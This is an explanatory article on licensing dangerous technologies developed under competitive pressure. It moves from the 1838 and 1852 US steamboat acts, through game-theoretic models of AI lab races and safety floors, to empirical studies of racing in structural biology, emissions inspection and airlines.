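# Licensing dangerous technologies developed under competitive pressure

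## What a licence is and what it replaces

A licence is a public authority's permission to begin an activity that would be illegal without it. The authority can refuse a licence or later withdraw it. Governments license airline pilots, nuclear power stations and new medicines. People disagree about whether governments should also license newer dangerous technologies, especially when developers are in a race, where finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. A developer that spends time on safety may then lose the race, so each has a reason to spend less time on it than all of them would want. Industry rules, lawsuits and insurance might correct this without licensing.

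The dispute is older than any of these technologies. In the United States, federal safety regulation began with the steamboat.

### The steamboat acts

Boats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries used high-pressure engines, which were light, cheap and strong enough for swift, shallow water. Their captains raced each other, often with passengers urging them on. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) retells an 1830 report of a captain who saw another boat overtake his. He jumped on the safety valve, which lets steam out before the boiler bursts, and swore to win or blow up.

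It is less clear how many explosions racing caused. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) calls racing a debatable cause and points out that the great majority of boilers burst at or near docks. A boat that stopped for passengers kept its fires burning to avoid losing time raising steam again. But the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Keeping the fires burning also traded safety for time, though in a more routine way than racing.

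In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed more than a hundred people. That July, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required owners to take out a new licence for each steamboat and support it with inspection certificates, renewed yearly for the hull and every six months for the boilers. The owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection, and the act did not specify any test. Its harsher provisions applied only after a disaster. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a lawsuit the explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise.

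The 1838 act created a licence in name, but an owner had to prove almost nothing to get one. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board, taking the master's word that all was well. Lawsuits also had little effect. Langlois and colleagues explain that victims seldom sued, partly because the typical owner had too little money to pay.

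The U.S. Congress rewrote the system in August 1852. The new law barred customs officers from issuing papers to a passenger steamer without "satisfactory evidence" that it complied. The Treasury paid the inspectors' salaries. Every year they had to test each high-pressure boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch.

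The act also required engineers and pilots to be licensed. A local board examined each engineer's character, habits, knowledge and experience, and gave those it approved a one-year certificate. The board could revoke the certificate for negligence or lack of skill, and the holder could appeal to a supervising inspector. Anyone who worked without a licence, or hired someone who did, had to pay a penalty of a hundred dollars. An applicant rejected as unfit in one district could not simply apply in another.

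The historian John G. Burke, in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), treated all this as a success: an unregulated industry had failed, and increasingly enlightened federal law put it right. The death figures seem at first to bear Burke out. Multiplying the yearly death rates in Langlois and colleagues by the traffic gives these totals for the western rivers, where a person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile:

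| Years | Deaths from boiler explosions | Person-miles (millions) | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837–44 | 777 | 5,981 | 130 |
| 1845–52 | 1,191 | 12,035 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 578 | 20,752 | 28 |

Deaths fell by half after 1852 while traffic grew by more than 70 percent. *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (The Waterways Journal, 2018) gives a smaller fall for steamboat deaths in general, to 65 percent of the earlier total.

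None of this proves that the 1852 act caused the improvement. Travel had been getting safer per mile long before then, and Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the 1838 act. Several better devices also spread in the years just before the 1852 act, including a pump that kept feeding the boilers while the boat stood still. The totals also depend on a handful of disasters. Explosions on the western rivers killed 10 people in 1853 and 114 in 1854.

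Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from the existing trend. After controlling for time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, they still found a sharp drop after 1852, with about two-thirds fewer explosions per person-mile. They then projected the earlier trend forward. The projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate in 1860. On that reading, the act brought forward much of an improvement that was coming anyway. This would still have saved many lives, but it is a smaller achievement than Burke described.

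Even this estimate is for the whole act, which introduced pressure tests, locked safety valves and licensed engineers together. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure tests. The early gains also did not hold steady. Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions* credited the inspectors with about three quiet years, then complained that western boats were again earning their old name of "floating coffins".

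### Who must prove what, and when

The steamboat acts combined several legal tools that people often treat as one. The tools differ in who has to prove something, what they have to prove, and when. The table lists them by the burden each puts on the firm before it starts work, from lightest to heaviest.

| Tool | Who must prove what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | Firms satisfy only themselves or their trade body | When they choose |
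| Liability | The injured person proves that the firm caused the harm and, usually, was at fault | After the harm |
| Standard with later enforcement | The regulator proves that the firm broke a rule | After the activity begins, whether or not harm follows |
| Disclosure duty | The firm reports specified facts, and answers for their truth | Usually while the activity runs |
| Registration | The firm states who it is and what it is doing | Before the activity begins |
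| Licence | The applicant proves that it meets the authority's conditions | Before the activity begins, and often again at renewal |

Self-governance means safety rules that firms or their trade bodies write and enforce without legal compulsion. The river engineers tried this. According to Bernhardt, their associations investigated accidents that implicated their own members but had no power over the untrained, low-paid men whom owners kept hiring.

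A standard is a legal rule about how to carry on an activity. The 1838 act contained several, such as the duty to show signal lights at night. This duty did not require a captain to get permission before sailing. If he sailed without lights, the government had to discover the breach and sue for the two-hundred-dollar penalty.

Registration and licensing are easy to confuse because both come before the activity, but only a licensing authority can refuse permission. A registrar has to enter a boat once the form is complete, however unsafe the boat is, while a licensing authority must be satisfied before the boat can leave the dock. A firm that needs a licence therefore has to wait if the licensing board does nothing, whereas a firm subject only to a standard can carry on until an inspector acts.

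Rules of the same type can fall at different points on this scale. The 1838 act remained a rule of liability, but it moved part of the burden of proof from the victim to the owner by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence. The strictest form of licence is approval regulation, in which the authority judges each product on evidence that the applicant supplies and refuses approval if that evidence is inconclusive.

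### Persons, firms, facilities and products

A licence can attach to a person, a firm, a facility or a product. The 1852 steamboat act licensed engineers and pilots. It also licensed each vessel in service, which is closest to licensing a facility, since inspectors judged the condition of a particular boat and came back every year. It did not license steamboat companies, so anyone could own a boat, and it did not approve boiler designs for general sale, as a product licence would.

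The choice matters because each kind of licence catches a different failure. Congress needed to license both engineers and boilers, since a skilled engineer might be running a cracked boiler and a drunk engineer might let a sound boiler run dry.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) makes similar distinctions for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One licence could cover the data centre where a company trains a model, a second could cover the model's development, and a third could cover its release. Smith argues that licensing only the release would come too late for some dangers, because a thief could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre before the developer applied for a licence.

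### The argument from racing

The central case for licensing a technology that rivals are racing to develop has four steps.

1. Racing lowers safety. A developer that stops to test or repair may lose to one that does not.
2. Outsiders bear much of the harm, so the developers' own losses are too small a deterrent.
3. Firms cannot bind themselves. Each might accept a stricter rule if its rivals kept to it, but none can be sure that they will.
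4. An outside authority can bind them all at an acceptable cost. It sets a safety floor, a minimum that every covered competitor must meet, and keeps out those who fall below it.

This argument fails if any of its four steps fails, though a licence might still be justified on other grounds. The steamboats illustrate all four steps but don't show whether any of them holds in general, so each needs testing against fuller records from medicines, aircraft, nuclear power and AI.

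The dock explosions are better evidence for the first step than the famous races are, because they show owners and crews giving up safety every day to save time. But the river trade was only partly a race, since a boat that came in second still had its cargo and its fares.

The explosion of the Knoxville at the New Orleans wharf in December 1850 clearly supports the second step. Bernhardt relates that one of its boilers passed through the cabin of the neighbouring boat and landed in the ladies' cabin of the next. The people on those boats had not chosen the Knoxville's engineer, whereas its own passengers had at least chosen the boat. Opponents of regulation argued that owners would keep their boats safe for fear of losing customers. The Senate Committee on Commerce replied that owners worked through agents who had less at stake, and that insurance reduced the owners' risk "without abating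 that of the public".

On the third step, Langlois and colleagues report that steamboat owners themselves pressed for the licensing of engineers. One explanation is that the owners were in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, but all end up worse off when everyone does. An owner who paid for a skilled engineer had higher costs than a rival who did not, and a compulsory licence removed the temptation to save money by hiring an unskilled one. Langlois and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation, that owners wanted the government and the engineers to bear the cost of selection and training. Both explanations may be true.

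The fourth step depends on coverage and enforcement. The 1852 act exempted ferries, tugs and foreign vessels. A certificate also does little if nobody enforces its terms. When explosions returned to the western rivers after the quiet years, Scientific American blamed the way officials were carrying out the law.

### The case against

Opponents reply that licences protect incumbents and slow useful technology, and that the authority may know less than the firms it judges.

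Licensing may favour incumbents, partly because an established firm can spread the cost of an application over large sales, while a newcomer has to pay before it has sold anything. Incumbents also help to write the rules. Langlois and colleagues record that in 1852 steamboat owners persuaded Congress to drop the provision that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which reduced their liability in the same act that tightened inspection. But the industry was divided over the law. Eastern owners tended to oppose it, and Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported a petition in St. Louis, signed by captains, pilots and engineers, to postpone it. Proposals to license AI multiplied in 2023. Smith favours licensing but concedes that overly complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies or halt progress unnecessarily.

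Delaying a technology also harms people, though the harm is harder to count. Steamboats were opening the West to trade, and many in the industry thought it reckless to hamper them just as the benefits were arriving. William C. Redfield, a steamship agent whom Bernhardt quotes, also argued that regulation would do more harm than good by relieving owners of responsibility. An owner with a valid certificate can say that the inspector approved the boiler.

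The objection about knowledge has the best evidence. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water entering a boiler full of overheated steam would flash into vapour at enormous pressure. Four years after they finished, the Senate committee still gave much the same idea as a cause of explosions. River engineers were no better informed, since few had seen the results. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research, despite spreading slowly, may have done more for safety than the inspections did. If so, the government's most useful contribution was information, which it could provide without licensing anyone.

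After 1852 the Treasury, whose officials could keep an unsafe boat at the dock, also backed a particular device, the Evans safety guard. It used an alloy that melted when a boiler overheated, warning the engineer. By 1855 it was on hundreds of boats. According to Bernhardt, it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it a "humbug", and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

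## How a race lowers safety: the formal models

The case for licensing begins with the claim that racing lowers safety. Several researchers have modelled this claim mathematically. In their models, each developer chooses how careful or how fast to be, knowing that its rivals are choosing too. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. These models can show when a developer would gain by cutting corners, but they cannot prove that real firms do so.

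### Two teams and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models races to build AI, though the model also fits similar races with a large advantage to finishing first. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers its score by one unit. The team with the highest score wins, and only its technology affects the outcome. That technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

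A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its technology works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity"; it measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The follower therefore compares two payoffs:

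- If it undercuts the leader and wins, it can expect just under s − D.
- If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e).

The follower holds back as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than D/e, capped at 1. If the two teams are evenly matched (D = 0) and care at all about who wins (e > 0), this limit is zero and they take no precautions.

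Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on ability and the less a team gains by skimping on safety. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
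| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When all capabilities are known, extra teams shrink the expected gap between first and second place, which the leader uses to take safety precautions. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, cutting safety improves a team's chances by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added risk matters to the team only if it wins, which is less likely in a larger field, so it has more reason to cut safety. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and they seldom win against many rivals.

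Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. This is because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

### Adding a safety floor

*Racing to the Precipice* does not include a regulator. The example below adds a safety floor to its model, which a licensing authority might impose on both teams or only on the one it can regulate. The leader is ahead by D = 0.2, and e = 1.

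| Rule | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 0.2 | 0 | Leader | 80% |
| Floor of 0.5 on both | 0.7 | 0.5 | Leader | 30% |
| Floor of 0.5 on the leader alone | 0.5 | just under 0.3 | Rival | about 70% |
| Floor of 0.3 on the leader alone | 0.3 | just under 0.1 | Rival | about 90% |

Without a licence, the leader can set its safety level no higher than D/e = 0.2 and still win. If a licence requires both teams to keep safety at 0.5 or above, the rival can't go lower, so the leader can add 0.2 to that minimum and still win at 0.7, which is safer than the law requires.

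If the floor binds only the leader, the leader cannot set its safety below 0.5, and the unlicensed rival wins by choosing just under 0.3. The more capable team therefore loses the race because of the licence. The chance of disaster is still about ten percentage points lower than with no licence, because the rival only has to undercut a fairly careful opponent.

A weaker safety floor on the leader alone is riskier than having no licence. If the leader's floor is 0.3, the rival has to lower its own safety level to just under 0.1 to win. A floor that binds only the leader raises the risk if it is between D/e and D + D/e, here between 0.2 and 0.4. If the floor of 0.3 applied to both teams, the leader could choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50 percent.

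These figures show how a floor works, but an authority cannot use them to decide how high to set one. The model does not count delay as a drawback, so a floor of 1 on both teams would always look best. It also treats safety as a number that the authority can observe.

### How much of the hurry comes from the race

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the direction of the effect but not a realistic size. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate the size and to separate two reasons AI companies, or labs, might hurry. The first is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab has better odds of winning if it arrives earlier. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab, but each lab counts only its own share of the risk that its speed adds.

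In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The labs are in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower usually lowers the risk, because safety research has more time to build up before each advance in capability. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by 2.5.

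Gan then asks how much a further month of delay must reduce the total risk before a lab will accept it. Here the total risk is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For a rule that binds all the labs together, the answer is r, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. For a racing lab it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 percent for each month. Of this, 0.25 is ordinary discounting, 0.5 comes from the hazard externality and about 7.5 comes from the contest. A common rule would accept the delay for 0.25 percent.

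Removing the two forces separately and then together gives these results:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the added risk depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the risk in effect gives triple weight to everything it gains from speed, including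 the prize.

None of these numbers comes from observing labs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to make this their best choice. Whatever the other forces could not explain was therefore attributed to the contest. When Gan started from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share fell to 44 percent.

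The method fails below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed. This limit is awkward because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model should be higher.

The result for one lab acting alone matters more for licensing. If a single lab adopts the common rule's slow pace, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three labs.

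### The White House accord in the model

Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies voluntarily accepted safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed. In the model, each lab still gains as much from going faster, so the race does not slow down.

The audits might still lead labs to do more safety work. To see how much this could help, Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The labs put all the rest into capability, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowered the chance to about 4 percent. When Gan assumed instead that audits make safety research more productive, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

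The accord does not require labs to do five times as much safety research, so the 54 percent figure is not a forecast of its effect. Gan also did not account for what the monitoring itself might catch, such as a model too dangerous to release.

Safety rules have far less effect in Gan's model than in the example with two floors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions use up a team's lead, so a floor on safety also limits speed. In Gan's model, a lab can divert computing power from its customers to safety and speed up at the same time. A licence that checks only a firm's safety work could therefore let the race continue, unless that work takes time the firm cannot recover elsewhere.

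### Whether more rivals make a race worse

In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that risk rises with the number of competitors, using a different model. In that model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster.

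Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identified a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so limiting computing power could make it more dangerous. A licence that keeps the number of firms small may raise prices but also improve safety, which complicates the complaint that licences protect incumbents. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may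 want common rules because these ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. That may be one reason steamboat owners asked Congress to license engineers.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that more rivals can make a race safer. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its version of a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if any player goes past an unknown threshold. A single developer would be fairly careful. Recklessness is greatest with two rivals and falls as more join.

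Players gain less from loosening their restrictions as the field grows, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. The gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. Polborn obtains this result when the prize is fairly small. Under the formula, two players are more reckless than three only if the most reckless player values winning less than it fears the catastrophe. Another player adds no danger of its own in this model, because the risk depends only on the loosest restrictions. When Gan instead gave each new lab its own risk, the total risk rose with the number of labs.

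A developer's customers can also compete with each other. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies lose business when the language model gives bad advice, so they will pay more for a safer one. Because a single round of safety training benefits every agency, the provider's return on that training grows with the number of buyers, and so does its spending on safety.

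This is a real incentive, but it has limits even in Tsoy's model:

- The provider spends less on safety as the buyers' products become more alike, if it charges by the amount of text processed.
- It may also spend less than the buyers would jointly be willing to pay for, because each negotiates its fee separately.
- When there are few buyers, adding more can lower the total level of safety, because each buyer then does less safety training of its own.

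Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and models a single provider with no rivals. The model is therefore good evidence that customers can discipline a supplier over everyday errors, but it is not evidence against the argument that competing suppliers will neglect rarer and larger dangers.

### When rivals can respond

In the models so far, each firm chooses its speed or safety level once, but real firms can watch their rivals and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a constant speed g. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety research.

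Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single rate of disaster, and the outcome depends on how that rate compares with two cutoffs. The cutoffs depend on α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β, the rate at which its rival's capability reduces that profit.

| Danger of racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race, and permanent pacing cannot hold |
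| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing can each sustain themselves |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can sustain itself, and permanent racing cannot |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The lower cutoff depends on α − β because that is what each firm gains when both advance together. If the danger is below this cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by holding back together. The upper cutoff depends on α but not β because it applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If the danger is between the cutoffs, such a firm does best to race too, even though both firms would prefer that both hold back.

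A licence would serve a different purpose in each range. In the middle range, the firms want the same outcome, and the authority mainly has to convince each that the other will comply. In the lowest range, they would resist any limit. But Fudenberg and Koh count no losses beyond the firms' profits, so "low" danger means low compared with those profits. A risk that two firms think worth taking could still be far too high for everyone else.

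Pacing in the middle range also depends on quick detection. AI companies often have stronger models in-house than those they sell. If a rival's progress becomes visible only after a lag L, a firm that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone reacts. If the lag is too long, pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could prevent this by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

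Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing how close rivals were made the race more dangerous. The results differ because of timing. Armstrong and colleagues' teams move only once, so learning that a rival is close can only increase a team's incentive to cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's move, so each has less to gain by breaking away. If firms can adjust quickly, Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better, and a licensing authority could help slow the race by publishing what it learns about firms' progress.

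Some races may also be closer to a coordination problem than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination problem, each side wants to do what the other does, as when drivers choose a side of the road. *The role of cooperation in responsible AI development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines cooperation between AI developers without a formal model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formally models a race as a coordination problem. In the model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and once the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

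If both firms see each other's decisions immediately and trust each other to act rationally, they always stop by a definite point. If each firm learns very slowly that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster occurs. If each thinks it likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, racing to disaster is the only outcome. Between these extremes, faster detection can at first do harm, because it encourages each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that even faster detection removes this incentive to wait.

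### Which assumptions decide the result

The models' most important assumption is how much better it is to come first than second. When Gan halved the strength of the contest, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 49 percent, and when Gan doubled it, the labs raced as fast as the model allowed. In Polborn's model, if a small advantage is nearly certain to decide the winner, every player drops all restrictions, even when winning is worth very little compared with the harm of a catastrophe. The argument that racing lowers safety is therefore weaker for industries where the runner-up still makes a good living, as steamboat owners did.

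The models also differ on how precautions affect a developer. In Tsoy's model, extra safety training costs money but never makes the product less useful or delays its release, so a provider can't lose the race by being careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every precaution slows the team down. Many real precautions lie in between. A firm can often hire more inspectors without losing time, but it can't avoid the delay of a two-year trial.

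In all the race models, a disaster ruins the developers along with everyone else, and only their fear of this restrains them. That assumption may fit a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, but it fits a defective medicine or a burst boiler less well, since the firm responsible may survive and the victims may be strangers. A developer that expects to escape the harm has even less reason to be careful than these models imply, whether or not it is in a race.

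## Does competition lower safety in practice?

The race models assume that developers calculate how to respond to incentives, but real people and firms may not. Researchers have tested this by running a laboratory game that imitates an AI race and by measuring quality or safety in markets where firms or scientists compete.

### A race for two pounds

For the game, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company racing one other company. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same moment. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each round also paid a few units of game money:

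| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to whoever had gone furthest by the end. Tied players split the prize. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

Only the winner risked a penalty for playing unsafe, a "setback" that would take away everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Even at 90 percent, a player could gain by playing unsafe occasionally. If two players always played safe in a nine-round game, each would get 50 units of the prize. If one of them played unsafe in a single round, that player would win all 100 units, with a 10 percent chance of losing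 them.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they played unsafe, but the results supported neither prediction.

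The main findings come from analyses that were not planned in advance. After a rival played unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. At those odds, a player who otherwise had an even chance of playing unsafe would do so about 65 to 70 percent of the time. Players who were behind also played unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

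The finding about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played safe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when players' first-round choices were left out of the model (p = 0.113). If a player had just played unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The effect of a rival's choices is also less certain than it first looks. In a model that accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe choice by only about a third (p = 0.057).

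A game like this can test how people react to a rival, but it is a poor guide to how much risk a firm would take. Firms have far more than £2 at stake, and they have lawyers, boards and reputations. A developer may also harm outsiders, while the players could harm only themselves. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. It does give some support to models in which firms watch and respond to each other over models in which each firm chooses once.

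### Racing to publish a protein

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied races between structural biologists to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams usually can't see how far their rivals have got. The study used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records how well each structure fits the experimental data. Few other fields have such an objective measure of quality.

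Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how often a paper on its structure would be cited. They compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

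Important proteins may be harder to work out, but difficulty does not seem to fully explain the gap in quality between more and less promising proteins. Adjusting for the size and complexity of each molecule hardly changed the results. Hill and Stein also studied publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups had less reason to hurry, since they published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, against more than 80 percent for other scientists. Their quality dropped less steeply for promising proteins than other scientists' did, whereas difficulty alone should have caused an equal drop. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same laboratory head, the gap in quality shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the gap in speed was no longer statistically significant.

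In a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences, those who believed that a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

The loser of such a race still does fairly well. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish theirs. The race models suggest that safety suffers most when coming second is worth little, but in structural biology a modest advantage to being first was apparently enough to make people rush.

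Other teams later solved many of the same structures again and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Society can't count on a second attempt with a dangerous technology, because the first version may do harm before anyone corrects it.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test at a state-licensed private garage. The state also fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't compete by charging less, but it can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a garage that lost a driver also lost the repair work.

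*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in a station's pass rate. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. At new stations, which had few regular customers, the rise was about 0.29 points.

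Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, in case cars in areas with more stations were simply cleaner, and the effect remained. They also found that nearby rivals did not make stations more lenient if those stations tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, and so had no customers to lose.

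A difference in the inspection rules for older and newer cars gave sharper evidence. The inspection relied on the car's own computer, which stores fault codes. A mechanic can erase the codes, but the computer then has to repeat its self-checks while someone drives the car. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks unfinished, but newer cars could have only one. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones, where the stricter rule left garages less room to cheat.

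All these stations were licensed, and the state did enforce its rules. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But it had handed the inspections to firms that earned more by being lenient. Credit rating agencies have a similar incentive, because the companies they rate pay for the ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite research by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that credit ratings rose when a third agency began competing to rate companies' bonds.

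### New competition under an old regulator

The government loosened its economic controls on American airlines and nuclear plants but kept a federal safety regulator for each industry, so researchers could check whether safety then got worse.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no rise in accident risk after the industry's economic deregulation in 1978. However, accident rates were falling over the whole period, and accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a small harmful effect.

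Rose mainly tested whether less profitable airlines were less safe. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. For an average airline in the 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so good managers being better at both profit and safety probably doesn't fully explain it. The link was strongest for the smaller airlines and unclear for the largest.

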